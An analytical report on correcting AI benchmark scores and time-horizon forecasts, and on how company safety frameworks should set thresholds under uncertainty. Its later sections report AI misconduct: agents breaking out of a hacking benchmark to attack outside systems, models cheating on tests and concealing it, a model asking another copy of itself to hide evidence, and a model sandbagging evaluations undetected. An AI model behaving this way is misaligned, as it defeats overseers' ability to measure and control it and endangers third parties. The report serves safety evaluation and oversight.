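A level error can also cancel out. A forecaster might expect AI to automate coding when its horizon reaches 100 times that of Opus 4.6. If METR's figures are all double the true values, the target is doubled too, and the predicted date does not move. The error matters when the target is set independently of METR's figures, for example as a project that would take a person a year.

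### Errors that grow

Jain's reruns on SWE-bench Multilingual show an error in the trend. At the highest effort settings, Claude Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 points when neither model could reach the published fixes, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared.

Many forecasting models work with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a point is harder to gain near 100% than in the middle of the scale. In log-odds, the gain falls from 1.16 to 0.36, less than a third of its original size. These figures cover one family of models on one benchmark, and inflation did not grow between the two GPT models Jain tested.

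If the inflation factor k doubles every year, real time horizons grow more slowly than measured ones. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.33 doublings a year. One of those is inflation, which leaves 2.33 real doublings, or one every 5.1 months. Going from a 40-hour horizon to 2,000 hours, roughly a person's work year, takes 5.6 doublings, which would take 20 months at the measured rate and 29 at the real one. A constant twofold error would delay the same milestone by only 3.6 months.

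Nobody has shown that METR's horizons contain an error like this. METR counts detected cheating as failure, so only cheating that its reviewers miss could inflate the published trend. Under-elicitation may instead make the measured trend too slow. AISI's trend on hacking tasks was about 60% steeper with a larger token budget. If a measured doubling time of 3.6 months were too long by the same ratio, the real one would be about 2.3 months.

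A forecaster can get a first estimate of whether the error in reported scores is growing by rerunning one old model and one new one under the same strict conditions, without auditing every model in the series. If both scores fall by about the same amount, only the level needs correcting. If the newer model's score falls more, the growth rate also needs correcting.

The distinction also helps in assessing a recent criticism of horizon forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons at 80% success with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. But if horizons double every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap delays a milestone by only about 18 months.

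Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the delay won't be constant. But four months is a short period for estimating a trend, and much of the gap probably reflects the difference between tidy test tasks and real work.

### Keep every version of a score

Economists have long had to forecast from numbers that later change. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of a quarter's GDP within weeks and revise it for years as fuller records arrive. In *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (2001), Dean Croushore and Tom Stark of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collected snapshots, called vintages, of the American figures as they stood at successive dates. Researchers can use vintages to test a forecasting method on the numbers a forecaster would have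 had at the time, rather than on the revised ones.

AI forecasters need to test their methods on the scores that were available at the time of the forecast. METR's new task suite shortened the measured doubling time in January 2026, so testing a 2025 forecasting method on the new figures gives it information that nobody had in 2025.

Mixing scores from different harnesses can reverse a comparison. Opus 4.7 scored 84.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual in the standard harness, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.0% in the strict one. A database with only those two numbers would make the newer model look worse, though it scored higher than Opus 4.7 in both harnesses. Each entry should record the model and its effort setting, the benchmark version, the harness, web access, the token budget, the number of attempts, how cheating was treated, who ran the test and the publication date. When a figure changes, the forecaster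 should add a new entry and keep the old one.

METR keeps a dated log of this kind on its time-horizon page, with entries for adding Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 and correcting the fitting error on 3 March. METR also warns there that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a published horizon. A forecaster should enter these models as missing, because leaving them out would make the frontier appear to stand still until METR's next measurement.

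The old entries also show how large revisions tend to be. The six January re-estimates given earlier lowered horizons by about 7% on average, but the typical change was a factor of 1.6 up or down, which is 0.7 doublings, or about two and a half months of progress at the current rate. Someone who assumed in December that the newest horizons were too high would have been wrong in January, when METR raised them, and partly right in March, when it lowered them. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to adjust new horizons in either direction before METR revises them.

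Because scores may change, a forecasting model has reason not to take a new horizon measurement at face value. Suppose the trend predicts a horizon of 20 hours for a new model, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5, and the first measurement is 40 hours, with a typical error of a factor of 2. In doublings, the errors are 0.58 and 1. If they are independent, the best estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its squared error, which gives the measurement a weight of about 25%. The combined estimate is 20 × 2^0.25, or about 24 hours. A second measurement of 40 hours on an unrelated set of tasks would raise it to between 26 and 27. The drawback is that the forecast responds slowly when a new model really is far above the trend.

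The predicted date must then reflect this uncertainty, which a simple simulation can do. The forecaster draws a possible constant error and one that grows over time, corrects the whole series for both, refits the trend and records when it reaches the target. After several thousand repetitions, the spread of dates accounts for possible later revisions. A model that fits one line through the latest scores ignores those revisions, so its range of dates will be too narrow.

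Combining several benchmarks helps less than one might hope. If each score has an error of size σ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in the average of n scores is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Inflation in the coding reruns varied by about 7 points. Averaging five benchmarks with independent errors of that size would cut the error to 3.1 points, but if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would still be 5.4 points. Some correlation is likely, because a model that copies fixes on one public coding test will probably copy them on another. A sealed test, a mathematics test and a review by human experts are therefore a better combination than three versions of SWE-bench.

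Forecasters should also wait for more data before changing the growth rate when only one of METR's 50% and 80% time horizons jumps. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the two horizons had long grown together and then diverged. Opus 4.6 was far above the earlier trend at 50% but roughly on the line through o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80%. One commenter took this as a sign of noise in the recent 50% estimates, and another reported that some METR staff agreed.

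### The case against discounting

Forecasters who discount benchmark scores risk underestimating AI progress even more than they already do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

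| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

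Todd was more bullish than most on both benchmarks, so a blanket discount would have made an already low set of forecasts worse.

Some of these results rest on scores with no known audit, but the inflation documented so far is too small to explain the misses. The largest cut in Jain's reruns was 28% of the headline score. The same cut would reduce 94% on FrontierMath to 68% and 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro to 38%, both still far above the forecasts. Assuming a 3.6-month doubling time, the 3-hour forecast would have been right only if the horizon measured in April was almost five times too long. The other curves METR tried gave recent models longer 80% horizons.

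Other evidence does not depend on benchmarks. Revenue reflects demand more than ability, but leaked benchmark answers cannot raise it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, which had no published solutions to copy.

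The audits matter most for Cybench. Epoch AI compared 2025 forecasts with results and found that the median forecaster was close on most benchmarks but expected 62% on Cybench, where the result was 82%. When Kouremetis and colleagues forbade cheating, average scores fell by 13% to 17%. The same relative cut would lower the Cybench result to between 68% and 71%, and the forecasters' error from 20 points to between 6 and 9. This correction is speculative, because the audit used other models and gave them open web access. But the leading developers had not reported checking their hacking scores for cheating, so the forecasts may have been more accurate than they appeared.

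Revisions can also make a forecast look worse. Epoch AI first reported the 2025 OSWorld result as 66.3%, then revised it to 72.6% after the comparison with forecasts was published. The median forecast was 60%, so the revision doubled the miss from 6.3 to 12.6 points.

The misses Todd lists are also less independent than they look. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster rate would last. Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, and others who made the same choice would have missed on many benchmarks at once. Because these misses come from misjudging growth, they are little evidence of whether the starting scores were accurate.

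Forecasters also didn't all err in the same direction. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised that to about 75% as more data came in. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Most of the error came from the growth rate, so correcting the starting level would have helped little. Ten months of growth at the current rate would raise METR's February figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 82 hours. The same growth would raise the heavily corrected figure of 5 hours 20 minutes to 37 hours, still above the 24-hour forecast.

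Forecasters should therefore discount individual scores when there is evidence about how the developer obtained them, rather than discount the whole forecast. A 20% error in level equals about five weeks of progress, while Todd's forecast that models would reach 97% on FrontierMath only in 2030 was more than three years too late. Forecasters should lower the growth rate only if they have separate evidence that score inflation is increasing.

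### How the AI Futures Project uses time horizons

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the best-known attempt to turn such measurements into dates. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters chose the 80% time horizon they thought such a system would need. The model converted this horizon into a requirement for effective compute (training compute adjusted for software improvements) and simulated when developers would reach it. It also simulated how automation would speed up later research.

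*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how sensitive forecast dates were to METR's revisions. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The reasons included METR's new suite, three newly measured models and a shorter doubling time, which Kokotajlo cut from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

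A simple extrapolation shows roughly how far each change moves the forecast date, though the team's model is more complicated. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes would have to double 10.7 times to reach a work year of 2,000 hours. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 16 months, and lowering the requirement from three years to one brings it forward by about 6 months. The second change was a judgment about what full automation of coding requires, and it moves the date more than twice as far as a 40% correction to every horizon METR has published would.

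By August 2026, the team was unhappy with relying on horizons, since nobody knows which horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite one would. It added two alternatives, company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time and about 20 for the Automated Coder, with uplift minus 1 doubling every 5 months. That quantity would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

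Uplift is also hard to measure, because much of the evidence comes from employees' self-reports. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that informal polls of Anthropic staff put the speed-up at 12 times in October, while answers to an OpenAI survey imply about 1.3 times. Those figures cover research work as well as coding. But if today's coding uplift were 1.3 instead of 2, the simple calculation would put the Automated Coder almost nine months later.

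Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

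The largest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that scores on an internal index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in the AI Futures Project's earlier model.

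The 1.9 is a benchmark trend and could change like any other. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the tests are. If AI's share stayed at 80%, its speed-up would be between 1.1 and 2.5. At the low end, the result is much less surprising. If scores become more inflated over time, that could also look like acceleration, so it matters whether the index includes tests whose answers are public.

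Outsiders cannot settle such questions. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think such errors are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They could not firmly explain why their earlier model had failed.

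One of their methods keeps only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and its median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. Their simpler extrapolations mostly run from July 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the futures that match 1.7 treats an uncertain estimate as exact. It would be safer to keep all the simulated futures and weight each by how well it fits METR's full range, so that the earlier expectation of slower progress would still influence the result. Publishing the dates implied by speed-ups of 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 would also let readers update the forecast if METR revises its figure.

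Tadepalli also objects that a speed-up can have other causes. METR judged that faster growth in training compute explained little of the speed-up, but did not rule out compute for experiments as a cause. In one model that Tadepalli cites, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would multiply the pace of progress by 1.24 with no extra help from AI. This seems a serious gap, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute.

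Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and asks why anyone's view should depend so heavily on the exact points of one index. Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but could have done so months earlier, based on what the companies were already disclosing.

### Wording forecasting questions

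A question about a benchmark score can have two right answers if it doesn't specify which version of the score counts. Suppose a forecasting site had asked whether METR would find a horizon of at least 24 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The answer would be no under METR's standard rule, which gives 11.3 hours, but yes if the disputed runs are left out, which gives 71 hours.

Whoever writes a forecasting question first has to decide whether it is about the announced score or about ability. Opus 4.8 passes an 80% threshold on SWE-bench Pro in the standard harness but fails it in the strict one. Someone forecasting the announced score shouldn't discount for expected inflation, because the developer's figure will include it. A forecasting site could ask both questions with the same threshold and deadline. The gap between the forecasts would then show how much inflation people expect before anyone has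 audited the score.

A question about ability might read as follows:

> Will any model released by 30 June 2027 have a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours on the task suite that METR released on 20 November 2026? The answer depends on METR's central estimate as published on 31 December 2027, with METR's standard harness and with detected cheating counted as failure. If METR gives only a lower bound, a bound of at least 160 hours counts as yes. If METR publishes no usable estimate, the question is void.

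This wording specifies the suite version, the harness, the level of review and the date after which revisions no longer count. For a benchmark without METR's review process, the author should also state the web access, token budget and number of attempts, as well as who must have checked the transcripts and how many transcripts they must have checked. "Independently audited" is too vague, because one auditor may read 20 passing runs and another may rerun every suspicious task.

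The six months between the two dates give METR time to test the models and correct mistakes. METR needs at least one or two weeks for a typical evaluation and sometimes skips a release, so a question that closes on the day of release is partly a forecast of METR's workload. Six months would have been long enough to include METR's correction of the fitting error, made 11 days after it published its estimate for Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, published five months after the company recommended the benchmark. It would have been too short to include OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which came more than a year after the benchmark. A site can handle late corrections by keeping the official answer and recording the corrected one separately, so that researchers can score the forecasts against both.

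Void questions also need watching, because the strongest models are the hardest to measure, and questions about them are the most likely to end without a usable estimate. If a site drops those questions from its records, it removes many of the cases in which progress was fastest, and forecasters who expected slow progress will look more accurate than they were.

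## What company safety frameworks should do

Before anyone has audited a model's scores, a safety team often has to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for these decisions. Each framework lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and links the thresholds to safeguards. The thresholds describe what a model could do in the world, so the company still has to judge whether a model's test scores mean that it has reached one.

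### How test results become threshold decisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It has two levels, High and Critical. A model rated Critical needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough for a Critical rating in cybersecurity. A model meets the first if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It meets the second if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

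Benchmarks are part of the evidence, although neither condition mentions them. When OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Pro, it acknowledged that benchmark results inform its decisions under the framework, and that flawed results can end up "misrepresenting safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Anthropic commits to even less in advance. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July, it writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, but admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument.

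Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relied more on a safety margin. One let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The original policy also had a numerical buffer, meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods.

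The same review found that some tests under-elicited the model by leaving out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason in writing before answering. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating the model's abilities was low and began tracking the gaps.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework build in a safety margin by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level. A model should then trigger an alert before a successor can reach the critical level. This works only if the tests don't underestimate the model by more than the margin.

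As models approach a threshold, a company may be unable to show whether they have crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Without settling the question, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, a precaution similar to the analysis its policy required only for models that had crossed the threshold.

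### Unequal costs

An inflated score can make a company add expensive safeguards too early. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity, a few weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covered. Some of this was a response to the attack, so a mistaken rating alone might cause less delay and expense. The extra checks also sometimes stop users' legitimate work, including work by people defending their own networks.

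When a company releases a dangerous model without safeguards because a benchmark score understated its abilities, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks only risks that are severe and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, among other criteria. A correction to the score would therefore come too late to help.

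A simple rule takes both costs into account. Let p be the chance that the model's true ability exceeds the threshold, C_false the cost of adding safeguards that it did not need, and C_miss the cost of leaving out safeguards that it did need. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a framework requires safeguards at a true score of 70 or more, and a model's headline score is exactly 70. From experience with similar tests, the safety team expects inflation of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 8, so its best estimate of the true score is 60. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 70 is 1.25 standard deviations above that estimate, and the chance that the true score exceeds it is about 11%. A developer who thinks omitting needed safeguards is nine times as bad as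 adding unneeded ones should add them whenever the chance they are needed exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. It should therefore add them here, even though its best estimate is 10 points below the threshold.

The lowest headline score that justifies action depends heavily on the ratio of the two costs:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act if the chance exceeds | Lowest headline score that justifies action |
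|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80 |
| 4 | 20% | 73 |
| 9 | 10% | 70 |
| 19 | 5% | 67 |
| 99 | 1% | 61 |

At a ratio of 9, the allowance for inflation and the margin for uncertainty almost cancel out, so the safety team ends up using roughly the headline score. At higher ratios, it should act even when the headline score is below the threshold, although it believes that score is inflated.

A discount that suits a product claim can therefore be dangerously large for a safety case. A company that tells customers to expect 60 is being careful, because buyers want the most likely figure. If it writes that the model scores 60 and so needs no safeguards, it is treating an 11% chance of a miss as zero. The same limitation applies to the provisional discounts given earlier. For a reported score of 80% on unaudited public coding tasks, a buyer would use the central estimate of 72%, while a safety team should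 give more weight to the top of the range, 88%.

In the example, the true score can exceed 70 only if the headline score was too low, which copied answers cannot cause. The 11% probability of exceeding 70 comes from false fails, under-elicitation and chance, so a safety team that audits only for cheating will miss the errors that matter most to its decision. If the team learns that a small token budget probably lowered the score by 5 points, its best estimate rises to 65 and the probability of exceeding 70 rises to 27%.

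The threshold is uncertain too, because nobody knows that a model becomes dangerous at exactly 70 on a benchmark. If the estimate of the dangerous level has a standard deviation of 6 points, the combined standard deviation is 10 and the chance in the original example is 16%.

More testing is often the best choice when the decision is close. Here, the expected loss is 0.89 times C_false (the loss from a false alarm) if the company acts and 0.95 times C_false if it waits, so a test that settled the question would be worth up to 0.89 times C_false. This assumes the company keeps the model contained during the test, because a rerun after release cannot prevent harm that has already happened.

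The cost ratio, meaning how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, is the hardest number to supply. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, which would make a false alarm harmful to society as well as to the company. Those harms should count, but a company has an incentive to overestimate them because it bears the losses from a false alarm itself, while outsiders bear much of the harm from a miss. Before they know how the next model scores, companies should therefore publish the probability at which they will act. Outsiders could then challenge the ratio that this probability implies, which they cannot do when a framework refers only to a strong argument or a sufficient distance.

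### OpenAI's rating of Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra came close to this rule. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating, though it had not finished testing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, isolated its test environments, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

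If Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, the false alarm would have meant 25 days of restrictions. But "cannot rule out" could mean a chance of 1% or of 20%, and a less cautious company could use the same words but require a much higher probability before acting. Stating a probability would remove the ambiguity.

OpenAI also had to deal with contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but its training data could have included information about those flaws. OpenAI built a new version of the test rather than guess at a discount. The new version used 20 serious flaws, disclosed between June and August, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it could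 not have copied them from a published source.

The new test has only 20 tasks, so each is worth 5 points, but the previously unknown flaws are stronger evidence than any score. In expert-led assessments, Astra also took over a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a web page file. It combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to go from an ordinary user's access to full control.

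These results cover only a few systems, whereas the first condition for a Critical rating requires attacks on many, so OpenAI had to judge that the ability would generalise. That judgment was reasonable given the harm that could follow from missing such an ability. A company that waited for proof on many critical systems would not act until the danger it was trying to prevent was already present.

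The rule also applies to removing safeguards. Suppose an audit later lowers a model's score. The company has already paid to build the safeguards, so keeping them costs less than adding them did. If keeping them costs half as much, and a miss still costs nine times what a false alarm originally did, the company should remove them only when the chance that the model exceeds the threshold is below about 5%, compared with the 10% at which it added them. A downward correction large enough to have avoided adding safeguards may therefore be too small to justify removing them.

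### The AI Security Institute's test

In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute described the results as a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. This outside evidence is consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating.

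Zero Energy is a better test of the second condition than an ordinary hacking puzzle. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy's designers modelled likely threats, had the network's security design reviewed, and did not plant a route for an attacker to find. There was therefore no official solution to look up, and each model had to find its own path.

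The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards during the test. This is appropriate for a capability threshold, because the rating determines which safeguards a model needs. If the safeguards stayed on, a company could use their success as evidence that it did not need them. But results obtained without safeguards would be misleading as an estimate of what a member of the public could do with the released product.

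Two other factors made the attack easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. Even the fastest run took over five hours, long enough that a real company might detect the intruder. The head start matters more for the rating, because the second condition requires an attack from start to finish and the mistake let the model skip part of the start.

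A controlled rerun would be needed to measure how much the mistake contributed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the fastest cost an estimated $50. That result suggests the model's true success rate under those conditions is probably above 74%, but it does not show how often the model would succeed without the extra access. A safety team does not need to wait for the rerun, because OpenAI had already decided on its rating three months earlier, using separate evidence about browsers and operating systems. Both sets of evidence would have to be badly wrong to reverse that rating.

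### METR's judgment on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR faced a harder problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no usable time horizon for the model as a result of cheating. METR still judged, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

The trend deserved more weight than the measurement. If the trend were typically off by a factor of 1.5 and the measurement by a factor of 5, the method described earlier for combining a trend with a new score would give the measurement a weight of only about 6%. But a trend cannot reveal a sudden jump in ability, which a safety threshold is partly meant to catch, so detecting one depended on the other benchmark scores.

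Those scores may also have been inflated, but that would not have undermined METR's conclusion, because a model that looks ordinary on inflated scores is even less likely to be extraordinary. The conclusion could have been wrong if the model was under-elicited or if the benchmarks did not test the relevant abilities. Later experiments gave some reassurance on both points. Sol did poorly when Owen and Bye asked it to invent a training technique and when Kirgis and colleagues gave it an open-ended research question.

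METR's verdict was probably right, but it relied on Sol being far from able to fully automate research. That reasoning would be much weaker for a model close to the threshold. When a main measurement is lost, a framework should widen the range of possible abilities for the model, then check whether the threshold falls inside that range.

The arrangement also limited METR's independence. Its staff worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve the published account. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

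### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's current threshold for automated research, in version 3.4 of its safety framework, allows the company to act on a forecast. A model can reach the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress also meets the threshold. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would otherwise have predicted, and twice the fastest rate it had seen over at least three generations of models developed without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

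Under this wording, Anthropic can act before the doubling appears in its scores and without proving that AI caused it.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate that scores on Anthropic's internal index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

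A company that required an observed doubling could have done nothing on the grounds that 1.9 is less than 2. That would have been a mistake. If 1.9 is the middle of the plausible range, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is not far below half, so under the cost rule the company should act unless a false alarm is about as harmful as a miss. Rising inflation might explain part of the acceleration, but Anthropic would have needed good evidence that it explained most of it to justify waiting.

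Anthropic does not have to stop when a model reaches the threshold. Its plan includes ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave, and central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for problems. Passing the threshold can also trigger outside review, which bears directly on disputed evidence. If the public version of a risk report on such a model omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete version. Anthropic would ask the reviewer to publish an assessment within 30 days, including whether the redactions were reasonable.

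Nobody can audit a forecast on the day of the decision. Anthropic could make its forecasts easier to check later by publishing the scores it expects from its next models. If those models then scored well below those forecasts on clean tests, outsiders would know that the threshold decision had been early, and by how much.

### When a safety case depends on weak abilities

In October 2026, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk.

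Anthropic's policy allows a safety case to "rely heavily on capability limitations" when the risk first becomes plausible. Such a case is only as strong as the evidence that the model is weak. Inflated scores don't undermine it, because the model would be even weaker than reported, but a single undetected case of under-elicitation could invalidate it. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so monitoring would provide less protection if the capability estimate was wrong.

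Safety arguments that rest on a model being too weak to cause harm also go out of date. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. If the length of task that models can complete (their horizon) doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. Suppose a safety case holds only while a model's horizon is below 100 hours. For it to last six months, the true horizon must start at no more than about 32 hours. If the measurement could understate the true horizon by a factor of two, the measured horizon should be no more than about 16 hours.

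Anthropic's policy does require it to publish extra analyses between reports, both when it releases a significantly more capable model and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. These rules shorten the period a margin has to cover, but the second rule depends on Anthropic noticing the increase in risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further in principle, since the company now thinks developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is still writing the framework for this and calls full safety cases an aspiration.

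### Recording cheating as a separate finding

Marking a cheated run as a failure keeps it from inflating the benchmark score, but it can discard some of the most useful evidence about danger. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a test of writing software attacks, and a strict grader would record no success on the assigned task. Yet the agents had shown that they could attack a real target, which is closer than the assigned task to what a cybersecurity threshold describes.

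Counting such runs as passes would be wrong too, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A separate record avoids both errors, because the evaluator can ask what each shortcut required:

| What the agent did | Benchmark result | What the transcript adds |
|---|---|---|
| Copied a published solution to a Cybench challenge | Fail, then rerun without access | Very little about hacking skill |
| Crashed the target server on CVE-Bench | Fail | An ability to disrupt a service, though not the skill being tested |
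| Extracted hidden source code with the expected answer in METR's tests | Fail, then rerun with the loophole closed | Skill at finding weaknesses in its surroundings |
| Broke out of ExploitGym and into another organisation's systems | Fail | Direct evidence about cyberattacks, and a serious failure of control |

Most of the cheating that Dreadnode found on Cybench resembles the first row, and searching the web takes no unusual ability. A safety team that treated every tainted run as a sign of hidden ability would raise many false alarms. The separate record should therefore describe the method, how hard it was, whether the agent broke an explicit rule, and whether it tried to hide what it had done.

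METR reported that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would worry more if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

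Astra soon provided such a case. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. In tests that reproduced the benchmark's conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to reach those targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the improvement to better training, and Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught.

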